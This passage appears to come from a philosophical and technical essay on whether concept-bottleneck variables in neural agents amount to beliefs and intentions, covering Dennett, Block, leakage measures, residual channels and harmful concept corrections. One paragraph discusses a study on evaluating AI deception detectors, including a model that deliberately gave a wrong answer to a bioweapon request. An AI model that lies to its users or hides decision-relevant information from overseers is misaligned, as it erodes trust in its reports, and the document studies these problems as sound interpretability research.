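Proponents of concept layers have a good reply to the comparison with UNDERSTAND. A program runs identically whether its main loop is called UNDERSTAND or G0034. "Strategy" is more than a name because its definition supplied the labels used to train the variable, and different labels would have produced a different network. If the policy has no residual, all information about the attackers also reaches the action rule through the concept layer.

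There is also direct evidence from simulations in which Zabounidis and colleagues forced concept variables to fixed values and recorded what the defenders did. The team moved to the corresponding side, as if to intercept, when Strategy was held at "left" or "right". Holding Range at "yes" made a defender much more likely to attempt a tag. The team won less often when both defenders were forced to share a Target.

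The Strategy result still holds when described without mental vocabulary. Setting G3 to the value that normally accompanies attackers on the left sends the team left, so G3 both tracks where the attackers are and steers the team accordingly. The Target result is weaker. Two defenders chasing the same attacker would probably win less often, but so would two defenders confused by an unusual input. A record of which attacker each defender chased would have been more informative than the win rate.

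Proponents can fairly ask sceptics to name a result that would satisfy them. Otherwise a sceptic could answer every finding by renaming one more variable. McDermott asked only for evidence that the code implements *some part* of understanding, so partial success would count. Davidson points out that a person can be certain a rock broke a window without knowing any law that predicts which blows break which windows. By the same reasoning, an experimenter can establish that Strategy made the team go left without being able to write down the action rule. Causal opacity limits how much of the decision the explanation covers, but it doesn't make the causal claim false.

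A reasonable sceptic would accept that Strategy was part of why a defender went left if changing Strategy alone changed the movement in the way one would expect from its name. The effect should also appear when the prediction is false, for example when Strategy is "left" but the attackers are on the right, and equally large changes to unrelated variables should not produce it. To call Target an intention, the sceptic would also want the defender to stay with the attacker specified by Target when another comes closer, and to switch attackers when someone overwrites Target.

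A reasonable proponent would withdraw the explanation for any concept whose value did not affect the action, or affected it in a way unrelated to the concept's name. The lightly supervised x-ray model failed in the second way, because its grades got slightly worse when it received the true clinical values.

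## The view that beliefs and intentions explain when they predict behaviour

On a third view, which comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, a belief or intention explains what an agent does if ascribing it lets us predict the agent's behaviour across many situations. No internal variable has to correspond to the belief or intention, whereas proponents and sceptics of concept layers both look for an agent's reasons inside the agent.

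*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes three ways to predict what something will do. One is to calculate its behaviour from its physical make-up. Another is to assume that it will work as designed, as people do when they expect an alarm clock to ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. The third is the intentional stance, which treats the thing as a rational agent. The observer works out what it ought to believe, given what it has encountered, and what it ought to want, given its purpose. The observer then predicts that it will do whatever would satisfy those wants if those beliefs were true. Dennett holds that if this strategy yields many reliable predictions of a thing's behaviour, that thing really is a believer.

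He imagines a contest between a human and a Martian who can compute the path of every particle. They watch Mrs Gardner answer the phone. She says that the caller is coming home early with the boss, and asks the caller to bring a bottle of wine. The human predicts that a car will arrive within the hour with two people and a bottle. The Martian predicts the same, but has to calculate details such as the braking that avoids a collision five miles away. A Martian who saw only particles would miss that the caller could have brought about the same result in countless other ways.

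Dennett excludes cases where attributing beliefs and desires adds no predictive power. His example is a lectern, which could be said to believe that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and to want to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put, but we already knew that it would. Some concept predictions have the same problem. An observer learns nothing new from being told that a robot "intends to go left" when it is already turning left.

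### Patterns that are really there

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, gives a more exact account of what such predictions pick up. Take a picture made of 900 dots, each black or white. Sending it dot by dot takes 900 bits. If the picture consists of regular black and white bars with a few stray dots, one can send the rule and a list of exceptions instead. A pattern is real if some such description is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has found it:

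length of rule + length of exceptions < length of data

Beliefs and desires serve as a rule for predicting what an agent will do, and the agent's lapses are exceptions to that rule. Dennett's main example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on or off at each step depending on how many of their neighbours are on. In principle, one could build a chess-playing computer out of these cells. Predicting its behaviour cell by cell would mean following trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps. Someone who realises that it is playing chess can instead predict that White will make the best move available, and will often be right.

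On this view, "it thinks they are coming up the left and wants to stop them" explains a defender's movements in the game of tag if that description predicts the movements over many varied games. This would hold even if the network had no Strategy variable.

Davidson's demand that a reason be a cause seems to count against this view. Dennett replies that to find such a predictive pattern is already to find a causal power. For example, a restaurant sign reading "Free Lunch" draws bigger crowds in New York than in Tokyo, and changing what it means to passers-by affects the crowd more than changing its typeface. The belief produced by the sign makes a difference that ordinary experiments can test without identifying the brain state involved.

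In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) adopted this standard in AI research. Citing Dennett, they judge an understanding of an agent by how much it helps with prediction and planning, not by how closely it matches the agent's mechanism. Their network watches other agents in small grid worlds and predicts what they will do next, without access to their parameters or rewards. It learned that agents with a partial view can act on false beliefs. The agents had also learned to estimate where objects were, and the network could learn to predict those estimates. By Dennett's standard, such an estimate is one more thing to predict and has no special authority on what the agent believes.

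### The machine that looks everything up

*Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block, 1981) presents the main objection. Block defines psychologism as the doctrine that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it. On this view, two systems could behave identically in all actual and possible circumstances and still differ in intelligence.

His example is a machine that passes for a person in a typed conversation of limited length. Its builders have listed every sensible conversation of that length in advance. At each turn, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and types the next line. It seems to lack intelligence, because its builders did all the thinking.

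Block's machine is a harder case for Dennett than the two defenders with the same concept layer, one of which follows its Strategy prediction while the other heads for the nearest attacker. Dennett can tell the defenders apart by their behaviour, because they act differently when the team sweeps left and the nearest attacker strays to the right. By construction, no amount of watching would distinguish Block's machine from a system that works out its replies.

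Dennett could reply by drawing on *True Believers*, where he notes that adding ten per cent more inputs, or more freedom of action, tends to multiply a system's internal complexity many times over. A vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 10^300 strings of 100 words, and a table of even a tiny fraction of them would not fit in the universe. A compact system that behaves well in endlessly varied situations must therefore generate its behaviour in some way that takes less storage than a table. Predicting its behaviour successfully thus gives indirect evidence about what is inside it. In a later essay on zombies, quoted in *GAZP vs. GLUT*, Dennett calls Block's table a "fantasy".

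The reply removes the practical worry, but Block's point was about what is possible. If being a believer consists in being predictable in this way, the table would have beliefs if it existed. *Behaviorism and psychologism* also disputes the point of principle, arguing that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence.

The reply is also weaker for small agents. A lookup table with 1,024 rows could reproduce a policy that sees only ten yes-or-no concepts, and such a table is easy to build. Good behaviour is therefore poor evidence of how an agent works inside in the simple games where researchers usually test concept policies.

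Dennett doubts that patterns in an agent's behaviour must have matching structures inside it. He thinks some version of the idea that brains store sentence-like beliefs is probably correct, but he doesn't find the case for it overwhelming. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) give an example from chess in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. In a discovered attack, moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. A program that searches through possible moves may play so many of these attacks that opponents can plan for them. It needs no variable for "discovered attack", because it can find each one through a fresh search, but "It likes discovered attacks" would still describe the program well. If someone trained an extra output to announce discovered attacks, the program's moves would not depend on that output. So an ascription can explain an agent's behaviour even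 when a concept variable with the same name plays no part in its decisions.

### Is "the door is locked" a belief?

Calling a particular variable the agent's belief requires more than successful prediction. Suppose an agent in a grid game has to reach a room behind a door, and a key lies in a far corner. Its concept layer outputs a number d between 0 and 1 for "the door is locked". The designers trained this output on labels from the game's program. Philosophers have proposed several standards for belief that d could meet or fail.

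The most basic condition is that d should carry information about the door. Harding (2023) sets this condition for representations of grammar in language models. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) set a similar condition called accuracy, which requires a belief-like representation to be mostly right where one would expect the system to know the truth. For d, that means cases where the agent has seen the lock. Supervised training aims at this, so d will usually be accurate in situations like those in training. But if every locked door in training was red, d may track redness rather than whether the door is locked. In Herrmann and Levinstein's earlier tests, probes for truth in language models scored above 80% on common facts, but 40% to 60% once the test included negated sentences.

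Harding also requires that the representation could be wrong. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out that, on the philosopher Fred Dretske's strict notion of information, a state can carry the information that the door is locked only if the door is locked. That would rule out false beliefs, so the information condition has to mean something looser, such as correlation. On that reading, d easily meets this requirement, because an output of 0.9 for an unlocked door is an error.

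This requirement exists because errors should explain failures, and training doesn't guarantee that they will. Suppose d is wrongly 0.9. The error explains the agent's detour if it goes to fetch a key it doesn't need, but explains nothing if it walks straight through the door. *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops the requirement, partly because even a mostly inaccurate representation can support reliable success within a particular task.

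Herrmann and Levinstein's second criterion is coherence. Degrees of belief should roughly obey the laws of probability, and the same method of reading them should work for combinations such as "the door is locked and the key is in the corner". Training only partly meets this criterion, because separately trained outputs can contradict one another even though correct labels never do. A layer might give 0.8 to "the door is locked" and 0.7 to "the door is standing open", although the two probabilities can't add up to more than 1. The layer also has no output for the combination of lock and key. Multiplying the two separate values gives the right probability only if whether the door is locked is independent of where the key is.

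Herrmann and Levinstein's third criterion, uniformity, requires that one way of reading beliefs work across subjects. A concept layer meets this criterion by design for the concepts on its list, since a high number always means "yes". But they want uniformity so that people can discover beliefs in areas they did not train on. If the designers left "the guard is asleep" off the list, nobody can read that belief from d and its neighbours.

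Their last criterion, which Harding also requires, is that the system must use the representation as a belief, by combining it with goals. The concept loss does not ensure this. The same value of d should lead an agent that wants to get in to move towards the key, and allow an agent that wants to keep intruders out to rest. If a high d always triggers a left turn, whatever the agent's goal, then the action depends on d, but the system is using d as a switch rather than as a belief.

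William Ramsey similarly argues in *Representation Reconsidered* (2007) that anyone who calls an internal state a representation should say what job it does *as* a representation. A gun's firing pin responds to the trigger and sets off the cartridge, but saying that it represents the trigger adds nothing to the explanation of how the gun fires. Calling d a representation helps explain the agent's behaviour only if it matters to the agent's processing that d stands for the state of the door, for example because the agent consults d when comparing routes.

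Even a variable that passes all these tests might not be a belief. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) distinguishes a proposition from the attitude a system takes to it. Believing that an earthquake has occurred is very different from having that as a goal. Chalmers proposes "thought logging", a long-term project to build tools that list a system's attitudes over time. In his small chess example, the log records the goal of winning, the judgement that a certain queen move will win (with a probability of 0.8), the goal of making that move, and then the move. He uses "attitude" broadly enough to include the states of thermostats, which avoids the question of whether AI systems have minds.

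A thermostat shows how a belief differs from a goal. It represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims at 70. The first value changes to match the room, while the second makes the boiler change the room. Training pushes d towards a belief-like role because d's labels are facts about the door. Chalmers notes that current probes likewise suit belief-like states and don't obviously extend to goals. He would also like "reason logging", which would record a link wherever one attitude plays a substantial part in producing another. A list of concept values resembles a thought log but doesn't include these links.

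Herrmann and Levinstein say that their criteria can be met to different degrees. Label training makes d largely meet the criteria of information and possible error, and partly meet those of coherence and uniformity. It does not establish whether d plays the role of a belief in choosing actions.

### Intentions and forecasts

A variable can predict an agent's next move perfectly without being an intention to make it. Elizabeth Anscombe gives an example in *Intention* (1957). A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may end up identical. But if both lists include butter and the man has actually bought margarine, the man's mistake is in what he bought, while the detective's is in what he wrote down.

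The concept loss treats every intention variable like the detective's list. In the shared kitchen of Ni and colleagues, a partner's intention is labelled as whatever the partner handles next, and training changes the prediction when it doesn't match that label. This is reasonable for an agent trying to anticipate someone else. The loss on Target in the game of tag works the same way, even though Target is supposed to be the defender's own aim.

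Target would count as an intention, in the sense of Bratman and of Cohen and Levesque, only if it guided the chase over time. It would have to form before the chase and persist through it, even when another attacker came closer. The defender would turn after the chosen attacker if it swerved, try another route if one were blocked, and give up only once someone had tagged that attacker or catching it had become impossible. A forecast can be right at every step without guiding the chase, because it can change whenever the defender drifts towards another attacker. A steady Target value would not be enough to show an intention either, because the network could learn it from the labelling rule even if the defender wandered about.

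Dennett's compression test is a way to draw the distinction without looking inside the agent. "It is chasing attacker 2" can replace a long list of steering commands, and it also predicts what the defender would do if the attacker turned. "It will turn left now" is no shorter than the command it predicts. By this standard, an intention ascribed to an agent has to predict a course of action, including how the agent responds to obstacles.

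### When neither beliefs nor goals are known

Inferring beliefs from behaviour requires some idea of what the agent wants. Smith and colleagues, who take a broadly Dennettian view, say that if we know two of the three things, beliefs, desires and actions, we can often predict the third. We can usually assume that animals want to feed, flee, fight or mate, and infer their beliefs from what they do. But researchers are unsure what drives, if any, to ascribe to language models, so both the models' beliefs and their desires are uncertain.

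The agent at the door shows how much this can hide. Say it gives probability p to the door being locked. If it tries the door without the key, it wastes effort worth L when the door is locked and nothing when it is open. Fetching the key first costs c either way. An agent that minimises its expected cost fetches the key when

p · L > c

The agent fetches the key whenever that costs less than 4, whether p = 0.4 and L = 10 or p = 0.8 and L = 5. Its choices are the same in both cases, even though it thinks the door is probably open in the first and probably locked in the second.

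A bet would tell them apart. If both could win the same prize for guessing correctly, one would bet on "open" and the other on "locked". Herrmann and Levinstein describe betting as a standard way to find out what people believe, but point out that language models can't receive payment and may not care about money.

Smith and colleagues add two difficulties specific to language models. First, a change of prompt may alter what a model believes, start a role-play or give it a reason to lie, and these can look alike. Second, a model's only actions in plain conversation are its words, so nobody can check whether it acts against what it has said. In one of their 2025 examples, Google's Gemma 3 was told that a correct answer would help the user build a bioweapon, and was asked for a single letter. Gemma gave a wrong letter, which could have come from ignorance or a wish to deceive. But it often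 then said that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan, which someone intent on deceiving the user would be unlikely to do.

Game-playing agents are an easier case, because they take many actions besides talking and their designers wrote the reward. Even so, an agent may not be pursuing its reward. A defender trained to win at tag, for example, may in effect be trying to stay close to attackers. Smith and colleagues similarly point out that evolution selected animals for passing on their genes, but animals don't particularly think about doing so.

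Some of the uncertainty may be permanent. Dennett imagines two observers who interpret the same woman, Ella, in slightly different ways. They agree on most predictions and sometimes disagree on important ones, but each is right about equally often over the years. He holds that there may then be no further fact about which observer has identified her real beliefs.

Herrmann and Levinstein respond by looking inside the system, where researchers have much better access than they do with people. This helps, but their use criterion raises the problem of goals again. They note that a model trying to tell the truth and a model trying to deceive would both do better with truer beliefs, but would behave quite differently.

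A concept layer has an advantage here because its labels tie d to the door independently of the agent's behaviour. If d is a well-calibrated 0.4 and the agent stops fetching the key once the penalty for fetching it exceeds 4, then L must be 10, and an observer learns something about what the agent is trying to avoid. This calculation is valid only if the agent acts on d.

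## Whether a concept variable carries only what its name says

Suppose a concept layer outputs 0.83 for "the door is locked". A person reading the concepts takes this to mean "probably locked", but the action rule receives the number, which can carry much more information than a yes or no. With two decimals, the fifty values from 0.50 to 0.99 all round to "locked". If the network outputs 0.83 when the key is near and 0.87 when it is far away, the action rule can use the second decimal as a measure of the key's distance. This leaves concept accuracy unchanged and barely affects the concept loss.

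Joint training can produce such a code without anyone designing it. Leakage can even arise without pressure from reward. If an agent sees locks less clearly from a distance, an accurate probability that the door is locked will be close to 1 next to a locked door and perhaps 0.8 across the room, so the variable also carries information about the door's distance.

Researchers define leakage using the mutual information between two variables, written I(A;B). Let C_i be the true value of concept i, Ĉ_i the variable that reaches the action rule, and Y the correct answer, which for an agent is the best action. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, gives the two standard definitions:

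Inter-concept leakage: I(Ĉ_i; C_j) > I(C_i; C_j)

Task leakage: I(Ĉ_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y)

In the game of tag, the Range variable has inter-concept leakage if it reveals more about the attackers' strategy than the true value of Range would. It has task leakage if it reveals more about the best move than the fact that an attacker is in range does. The definitions compare each variable with the true concept because real concepts are often related. A bird with black wings is more likely to have a dark back, so a wing variable can reveal something about the back without leaking.

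Researchers can only estimate these quantities for graded variables. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports both for four kinds of concept model, with one training run each. The standard design scored 0.052 for task leakage and 0.012 for inter-concept leakage, while the leakiest scored 0.108 and 0.041. The lowest scores, 0.002 and 0.000, came from a model that predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts. A low leakage score therefore doesn't show that a decision depends on the concepts.

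*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses two simpler tests. One shuffles the concept labels among the training images and retrains the model. The labels then carry no information about the images, so a model that still predicts well must get its information some other way. The other test replaces the model's concept predictions with true values. If accuracy falls, the model was relying on something in its predictions besides the concepts. Grupen likewise put true values into the concept layers of a team of agents, and also compared joint training with training the concepts first. He took the comparison as evidence that joint training's better results did not come from "hacking" the concept estimates.

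Researchers noticed the problem soon after Koh and colleagues published their design. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and Bhatt (2021) criticised learned concepts based on which parts of an image the variables responded to. A variable for wing colour may be accurate without depending on the wing. Mahinpei and colleagues then showed in 2021, according to Espinosa Zarlenga, that graded values let the second half of a model use information about the task or other concepts. Havasi and colleagues responded in 2022 with models that pass on only a yes or no for each concept.

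### When the concept list is too short

Training has the strongest incentive to leak when the concept list omits something the decision needs. Let X be the observation and C the full set of true concepts. The set is complete if

I(Y; X | C) = 0

which means that someone who knows the concepts learns nothing more about the correct answer from the rest of the observation. Koh and colleagues' 112 bird concepts are complete, because each species has its own profile. Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, found that a linear rule given the true values of these concepts identifies every bird. With only 22 of the concepts, it identifies 84.9%.

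For an agent, the corresponding condition is that situations with the same concept values share the same best action. Raman and colleagues also use a stricter version, because choosing the wrong action costs more in some situations than in others. Let Q(s,a) be the total future reward for taking action a in situation s and following the best policy afterwards. For any two situations that the concepts fail to distinguish, find the action whose Q values differ most between them. The largest such difference over all these pairs is the abstraction error ε, and the reward an agent loses by seeing only the concepts is at most

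2ε / (1 − γ)²

Here γ is the discount factor, a number below 1 that sets how much the agent values a reward that comes one step later. If ε is zero, using the concepts does not reduce the agent's performance. Otherwise the bound is very loose. At the common setting of γ = 0.99, it is 20,000 times ε, so it is more useful as a reason to prefer concept sets with a small ε than as a guarantee.

Raman and colleagues' algorithm selects a fixed number of candidate concepts, leaving as little difference in Q as possible between situations that those concepts don't distinguish. They tested it in five simulated tasks, using a quarter of the candidates each time. When the concept values were perfectly accurate, it beat the best of three simpler selection methods in four tasks, with rewards 159% higher in balancing a pole on a cart, 44% higher in insulin dosing, 28% higher in a grid game and 5% higher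 in Atari boxing. It did poorly in Pong. It also largely recovered the 112 bird concepts that people had picked from 312 candidates, but this is weaker evidence for the method because choosing the concepts that vary most gave the same result.

Choosing concepts well also made corrections more useful. The researchers deliberately undertrained the agents, then corrected a random half of their concepts. Agents with the selected concepts then earned 87% more than the alternatives in the grid game, but only 0.5% more in boxing.

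A complete list of concepts removes one cause of leakage, but leakage can remain. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) reports an experiment in which the task was to name an object's shape and the object's orientation was irrelevant. A standard concept layer still removed about 21% of the uncertainty about orientation, beyond what the true concepts revealed.

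A simple, readable action rule can make a model depend more on the unnamed information in its residual. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, give the example of an answer that is "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is true. The two concepts fully determine the answer, but no linear formula can compute it from them. A model with a linear rule and a residual will therefore learn to get the answer from the residual.

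### Making the variables narrower

The simplest remedy is to pass on only a yes or no. A binary variable that is always right carries exactly the same information as the true concept, so it cannot leak. One that is sometimes wrong can leak, because the network might output "locked" for an open door exactly when this would make the action rule choose a left turn. Such errors lower concept accuracy, so an observer can use that accuracy to bound how much extra information the variable could carry. Graded values can carry extra information in their decimals even when concept accuracy is perfect.

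In another task from Almudévar and colleagues, models had to name the shape of an object in an artificial scene using concepts that were poor guides to shape. Every model predicted the concepts perfectly. The standard graded model named the shape correctly 99.9% of the time, while two models that passed on only binary values did so about 24% of the time. Since the named information was the same in all of them, almost all of the graded model's ability to recognise shapes must have come from information its concept names did not describe.

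They argue that ordinary training requires each concept variable Z_j to contain its concept C_j, but never requires it to exclude anything else. A variable that somehow encoded the whole image would satisfy the concept loss. Their remedy adds a penalty on

I(Z_j; X | C_j)

which is the information that the variable holds about the observation beyond the concept itself. When it is zero, the variable depends on the observation only through the concept. In practice, the penalty for a yes-or-no concept measures how far the variable is from a fixed number, +3 for "yes" and −3 for "no". Training thus pulls the variable towards the same value for every bird with black wings, whatever else is in the photograph. The model also adds random noise, which blurs the small differences that remain.

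The researchers measured leakage by estimating how much the concept layer reduced uncertainty about properties they had left off the concept list, beyond what the true concepts alone would reduce it.

| Task | Leakage, standard model | Leakage, strongest penalty | Task accuracy, standard model | Task accuracy, strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial scenes | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
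| Everyday photographs (CIFAR-10) | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Birds | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| Animals | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

The penalty eliminated the measured leakage in artificial scenes but barely reduced it in everyday photographs. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that complete removal is difficult when images vary a lot. Concept accuracy on the birds fell only slightly, from 96.3% to 95.8%. The researchers say the loss in task accuracy shouldn't count against the method, because it shows that the model relies less on unnamed information. That is right if the aim is an explanation, but a designer who needs the agent to perform well still needs a source for the missing information.

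The penalty also clarifies what overwriting a concept means. In a standard model with unbounded concept variables, researchers set a concept to "yes" by giving its variable a high value, usually the variable's 95th percentile in the training data. This also erases any leaked information the old value carried. In some of these experiments, correcting several concepts of a standard model increased its error.

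### Keeping beliefs separate from the residual

Another way to keep concept variables from carrying extra information is to put what the concepts leave out in a separate channel, called a residual. *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models* (2023) treats the standard design as the special case in which the residual has size zero. The difficulty is stopping the residual from duplicating the concepts.

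Oguntola and colleagues trained each agent's own beliefs only on facts about the game, so reward could not teach the agent to encode other information in those variables. They also penalised mutual information between the beliefs and the residual, which they estimated by training another network to predict the residual from the beliefs. If that network predicts the residual better from beliefs at the same moment than from beliefs at a different moment, the residual contains information about the beliefs. The penalty reduces this difference.

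The method was tested in a game with two landmarks, one of which is the target. Two green agents receive a numerical clue to their distance from the target, while a red adversary has to infer the target from the green agents' movements. The agents have beliefs about which landmark is the target and how strongly each agent's distance counts towards the green agents' reward.

If the residual is fully independent of the beliefs, a correlation between belief and action shows that the action rule uses the beliefs. A rule that ignored them would compute the action from the residual alone, so its actions would also be independent of the beliefs. For example, if the red agent reliably heads for the landmark it predicts is the target, its action rule must be using that prediction. Without independence, the residual could carry the same information, and the correlation would not show whether the rule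 used the prediction.

But independence alone doesn't show that the rule uses the beliefs, because a rule that ignores them satisfies the penalty perfectly. Oguntola and colleagues did not test this by overwriting beliefs. Agents that predicted only facts about the game behaved much like agents with no beliefs. Their action rule could have ignored the beliefs, or used them to arrive at the same strategy. The green agents' average reward rose from 1.89 without beliefs to 2.21 with beliefs about the game, and reached 2.76 when they also earned reward for predicting other agents' beliefs.

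Independence also doesn't ensure that the action depends on what the named belief describes. Suppose the observation contains two unrelated facts, each as likely as not: whether the door is locked and whether a guard is asleep. The belief variable records whether the door is locked. The residual records only whether the two facts have the same answer, so it reveals nothing about the door by itself. But the belief and the residual together reveal whether the guard is asleep, and the action rule can use them to respond only to the guard. Overwriting the belief would then change the action, even though the agent's normal behaviour has nothing to do with the door. The residual in the game of tag offers even less protection, because it is only roughly uncorrelated with the concepts, which is a weaker condition than independence.

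### The case for leaving some leakage in

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake. Real concept lists are almost always incomplete, so a model without leakage will perform badly, and people rarely accept a large loss of accuracy for a readable model. He proposes controlling where the extra information goes instead.

He divides each concept's representation into a part that an intervention overwrites, C̄_i, and a remainder, R_i. The remainders together are R, and the subscript −i means "all the concepts except i". Leakage is benign if it meets two conditions:

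Sufficiency: I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)

Localisation: I(Y; C̄_i | R_i, Ĉ_−i) ≈ I(Y; C_i | C_−i)

Sufficiency requires the remainder to hold all the information about the answer that the named concepts leave out. Localisation requires everything a concept contributes to the answer to be in the part that an intervention overwrites. If some of it were elsewhere, the model could still act on the concept's old value after a correction.

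To encourage benign leakage, he adds a training term called L_int. It is the model's average task loss after someone has overwritten every concept with its true value and left the remainder alone. Because the true concepts are already in place, the remainder can reduce this loss only by supplying what they lack. Under ideal conditions, the lowest loss a model can reach is

H(Y | C, R) = H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C)

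where H is the uncertainty left about the answer. Training cannot change the first term on the right, so minimising the loss maximises the information in the remainder, up to the limit that sufficiency sets.

L_int does not directly enforce localisation. Espinosa Zarlenga hypothesises that localisation emerges because neural networks tend to learn simple solutions. If a concept's true value always appears in the same variable, reading it there is simpler than encoding it again elsewhere. As evidence, he trained an otherwise ordinary network with L_int and no concept loss, writing true concept values into 22 chosen units during training. The network's own values for those units came to track the concepts moderately well, scoring 80.8, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect.

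His main comparison uses two models on the 22-concept bird task. The first has no residual and learned its classification rule from true concept values, which keeps leakage very low. The second adds 500 unnamed units and was trained with L_int. The first model identified the correct species 47.6% of the time, and the second 73.3%. Their concepts were about equally accurate, scoring 93.9 and 93.7 on the same scale. Corrections also helped the second model more.

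He then asked whether the two models use concepts in the same way. Both have linear rules, so each species has a weight for every input. For each species, he compared the five inputs with the largest weights in each model and found that an average of 4.31 appeared in both lists. Two separately trained versions of the model without a residual shared 4.45, which is not significantly different. Without L_int, the model with unnamed units shared only 2.01. He suggests that if people call the model without a residual interpretable, they could say the same of the model with unnamed units and L_int, because it explains its predictions at least partly and experts' explanations are often partial too.

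### What 500 unnamed units can do together

The weight comparison is good evidence that L_int made the rule rely on the named concepts. But it ranks inputs one at a time, while the prediction depends on their weighted sum. Suppose each of five concepts has a weight of 1, and each of 500 unnamed units has a weight of 0.05. None of the unnamed units would make the top five. Yet if every input has the value 1, the concepts contribute 5 to the score and the unnamed units contribute 25. The values of the unnamed units are also unconstrained, whereas concept values lie between 0 and 1, so a small weight on an unnamed unit doesn't necessarily mean a small effect.

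Debot and Marra propose a test of the combined contribution. They run the model normally, then run it again with the residual replaced by something that doesn't depend on the observation, such as a residual drawn at random from the training data. Their Sidechannel Independence Score is the share of predictions that stay the same. A score of 100% means replacing the residual never changes the answer. With 1,000 test cases, the measured score will usually be within about four percentage points of the true one. They found that existing models with residuals score low when trained only for accuracy, and that penalising the difference between the two runs raises the score substantially. For the bird model, this score would be a much better measure than the top five weights of how often the 500 units decide the species.

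The two bird models predicted the concepts about equally well, so better concept predictions don't explain why one was 26 percentage points more accurate at identifying species. The 22 concept values show which considerations pointed towards a species, but in many of the cases where only the more accurate model was right, they don't show what led it to the answer.

It is less clear what the missing information was. On the same task, Marcou and colleagues found that a model passing on only binary concepts got 47.9% right, while a linear rule given the true values of those concepts got 84.9%. A large part of the shortfall therefore comes from errors in predicting the 22 concepts, not from concepts missing from the list. The unnamed units may partly make up for those errors by carrying information about the named concepts.

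Their animal task gives a clearer result. A linear rule given the true values of nine concepts reached 76.2%. Models with a residual, which also used linear rules, reached about 92% with their own predicted values. Even perfect predictions of the nine concepts would not have let a linear rule do that well, so the improvement must have come from information the concepts don't name.

Espinosa Zarlenga replies that when the concept list is incomplete, no model can fully explain its predictions, leaky or not. This conflates explaining the model's decision with explaining the bird's true species. If a model without leakage can't distinguish two species and names the wrong one, its concept values still account for everything that went into its answer, though they don't explain why the bird belongs to the other species. In a leaky model, part of the decision itself goes unexplained. People may reasonably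 accept a less complete explanation in exchange for 26 points of accuracy.

L_int does affect whether the concepts matter. When Marcou and colleagues trained a model with 500 residual variables without it, correcting concepts barely changed the accuracy. With L_int, corrections worked about as well as in a model with only 20 residual variables. Their model also learns how the concepts and the residual vary together, so correcting a concept updates the related residual variables instead of leaving outdated information in place.

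### Corrections that make the answer worse

If a variable means what its name says, replacing a wrong value with the right one should usually help. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) proved in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* that benign leakage does not guarantee this. They showed that a correction can do any amount of harm even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency is as close to exact as one likes.

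Suppose, for example, that an agent should fetch a key exactly when the door is locked. Its concept variable for the door is wrong one time in twenty, whether the door is locked or open, and a residual unit signals each error. The action rule reads the concept and reverses it when the unit signals an error, so the agent always acts correctly. If a person corrects a wrong value, the residual unit still signals an error, so the rule reverses the corrected value and the agent does the wrong thing. Both of Espinosa Zarlenga's conditions hold in this example.

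Training with L_int would discourage this rule, because it tests the model's answers when all the concepts are correct, but it doesn't test them when someone has corrected only some of the concepts. A person supervising a model with fifty concepts will probably check only a few. The rule would then be applied to a mixture of corrected values, uncorrected values and an unchanged residual that may never have occurred in training.

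Verghese and colleagues tested this on birds with 80 different sets of 50 concepts. For each model, they corrected the concepts one by one in 512 random orders. They called an order harmful if the average loss at any point was higher than with no corrections. With L_int, correcting all 50 concepts slightly reduced the average loss, but 91.2% of the orders were harmful. They then added a second training term, L_mono, which penalises any increase in loss when one more concept becomes correct. This reduced the share of harmful orders to 51.4%, while task accuracy stayed at about 78%.

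The 91.2% figure measures only how often harm occurs, since an order counts as harmful even if the loss rises slightly at one of its many steps. The average worst increase was 0.0054 with L_int alone and 0.0004 with both terms. Harm was more common when the concept set left out more of what the task needed, which fits the idea that the model had learned to rely on particular combinations of concepts and residual.

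A harmful correction doesn't prove that a variable leaks. Verghese and colleagues point out that correcting one concept but not a closely related one, such as Position but not Range in the game of tag, can produce an unfamiliar combination of values even if the concept set is complete. The rule might then give a bad output because the values contradict each other, even if it uses both variables as their names suggest.

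### Concepts fitted to a finished network

Designers often lack concept labels for their task. They may then take a trained network, fit a small set of concept scores to its internal activity, and train a new classifier that takes only those scores as input. The labels come from another dataset or a vision-language model. Unlike the scores from an ordinary probe, these feed into the new model's decision, but they may still not match their names.

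Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, replaced the concept scores with meaningless random weighted sums of the network's activity. As they added more sums, accuracy approached that of the original network, because enough random sums preserve most of the original activity and a classifier can in effect reconstruct it. Methods with real concept names did only slightly better than the same number of random sums. High task accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the concepts are meaningful.

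The researchers then used artificial images of objects with a known shape, colour and texture, each belonging to one of 36 classes. For each set of concept scores, they compared a classifier trained on the scores with one that applied the correct rule for turning true concepts into a class.

| Source of the concept labels | Concept accuracy on the task | Accuracy of the learned classifier | Accuracy of the correct rule |
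|---|---|---|---|
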